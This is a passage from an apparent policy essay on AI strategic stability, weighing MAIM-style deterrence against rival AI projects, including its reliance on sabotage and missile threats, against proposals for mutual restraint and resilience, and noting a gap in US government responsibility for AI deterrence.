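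Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if it slowed a determined state down, forced it to spend money on protection or steered it towards safer methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise expect deterrence to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. They warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

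Both of Rehman's co-authors have proposed alternatives that rely less on attacking first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on what stabilised the Cold War and proposes making American AI resilient enough to discourage attacks on it. Resilience helps when information is poor, because a government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait for better evidence. But it conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. The United States has no office responsible for choosing between the two approaches. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) found in July that nobody in the government was responsible for extending deterrence to threats against AI.
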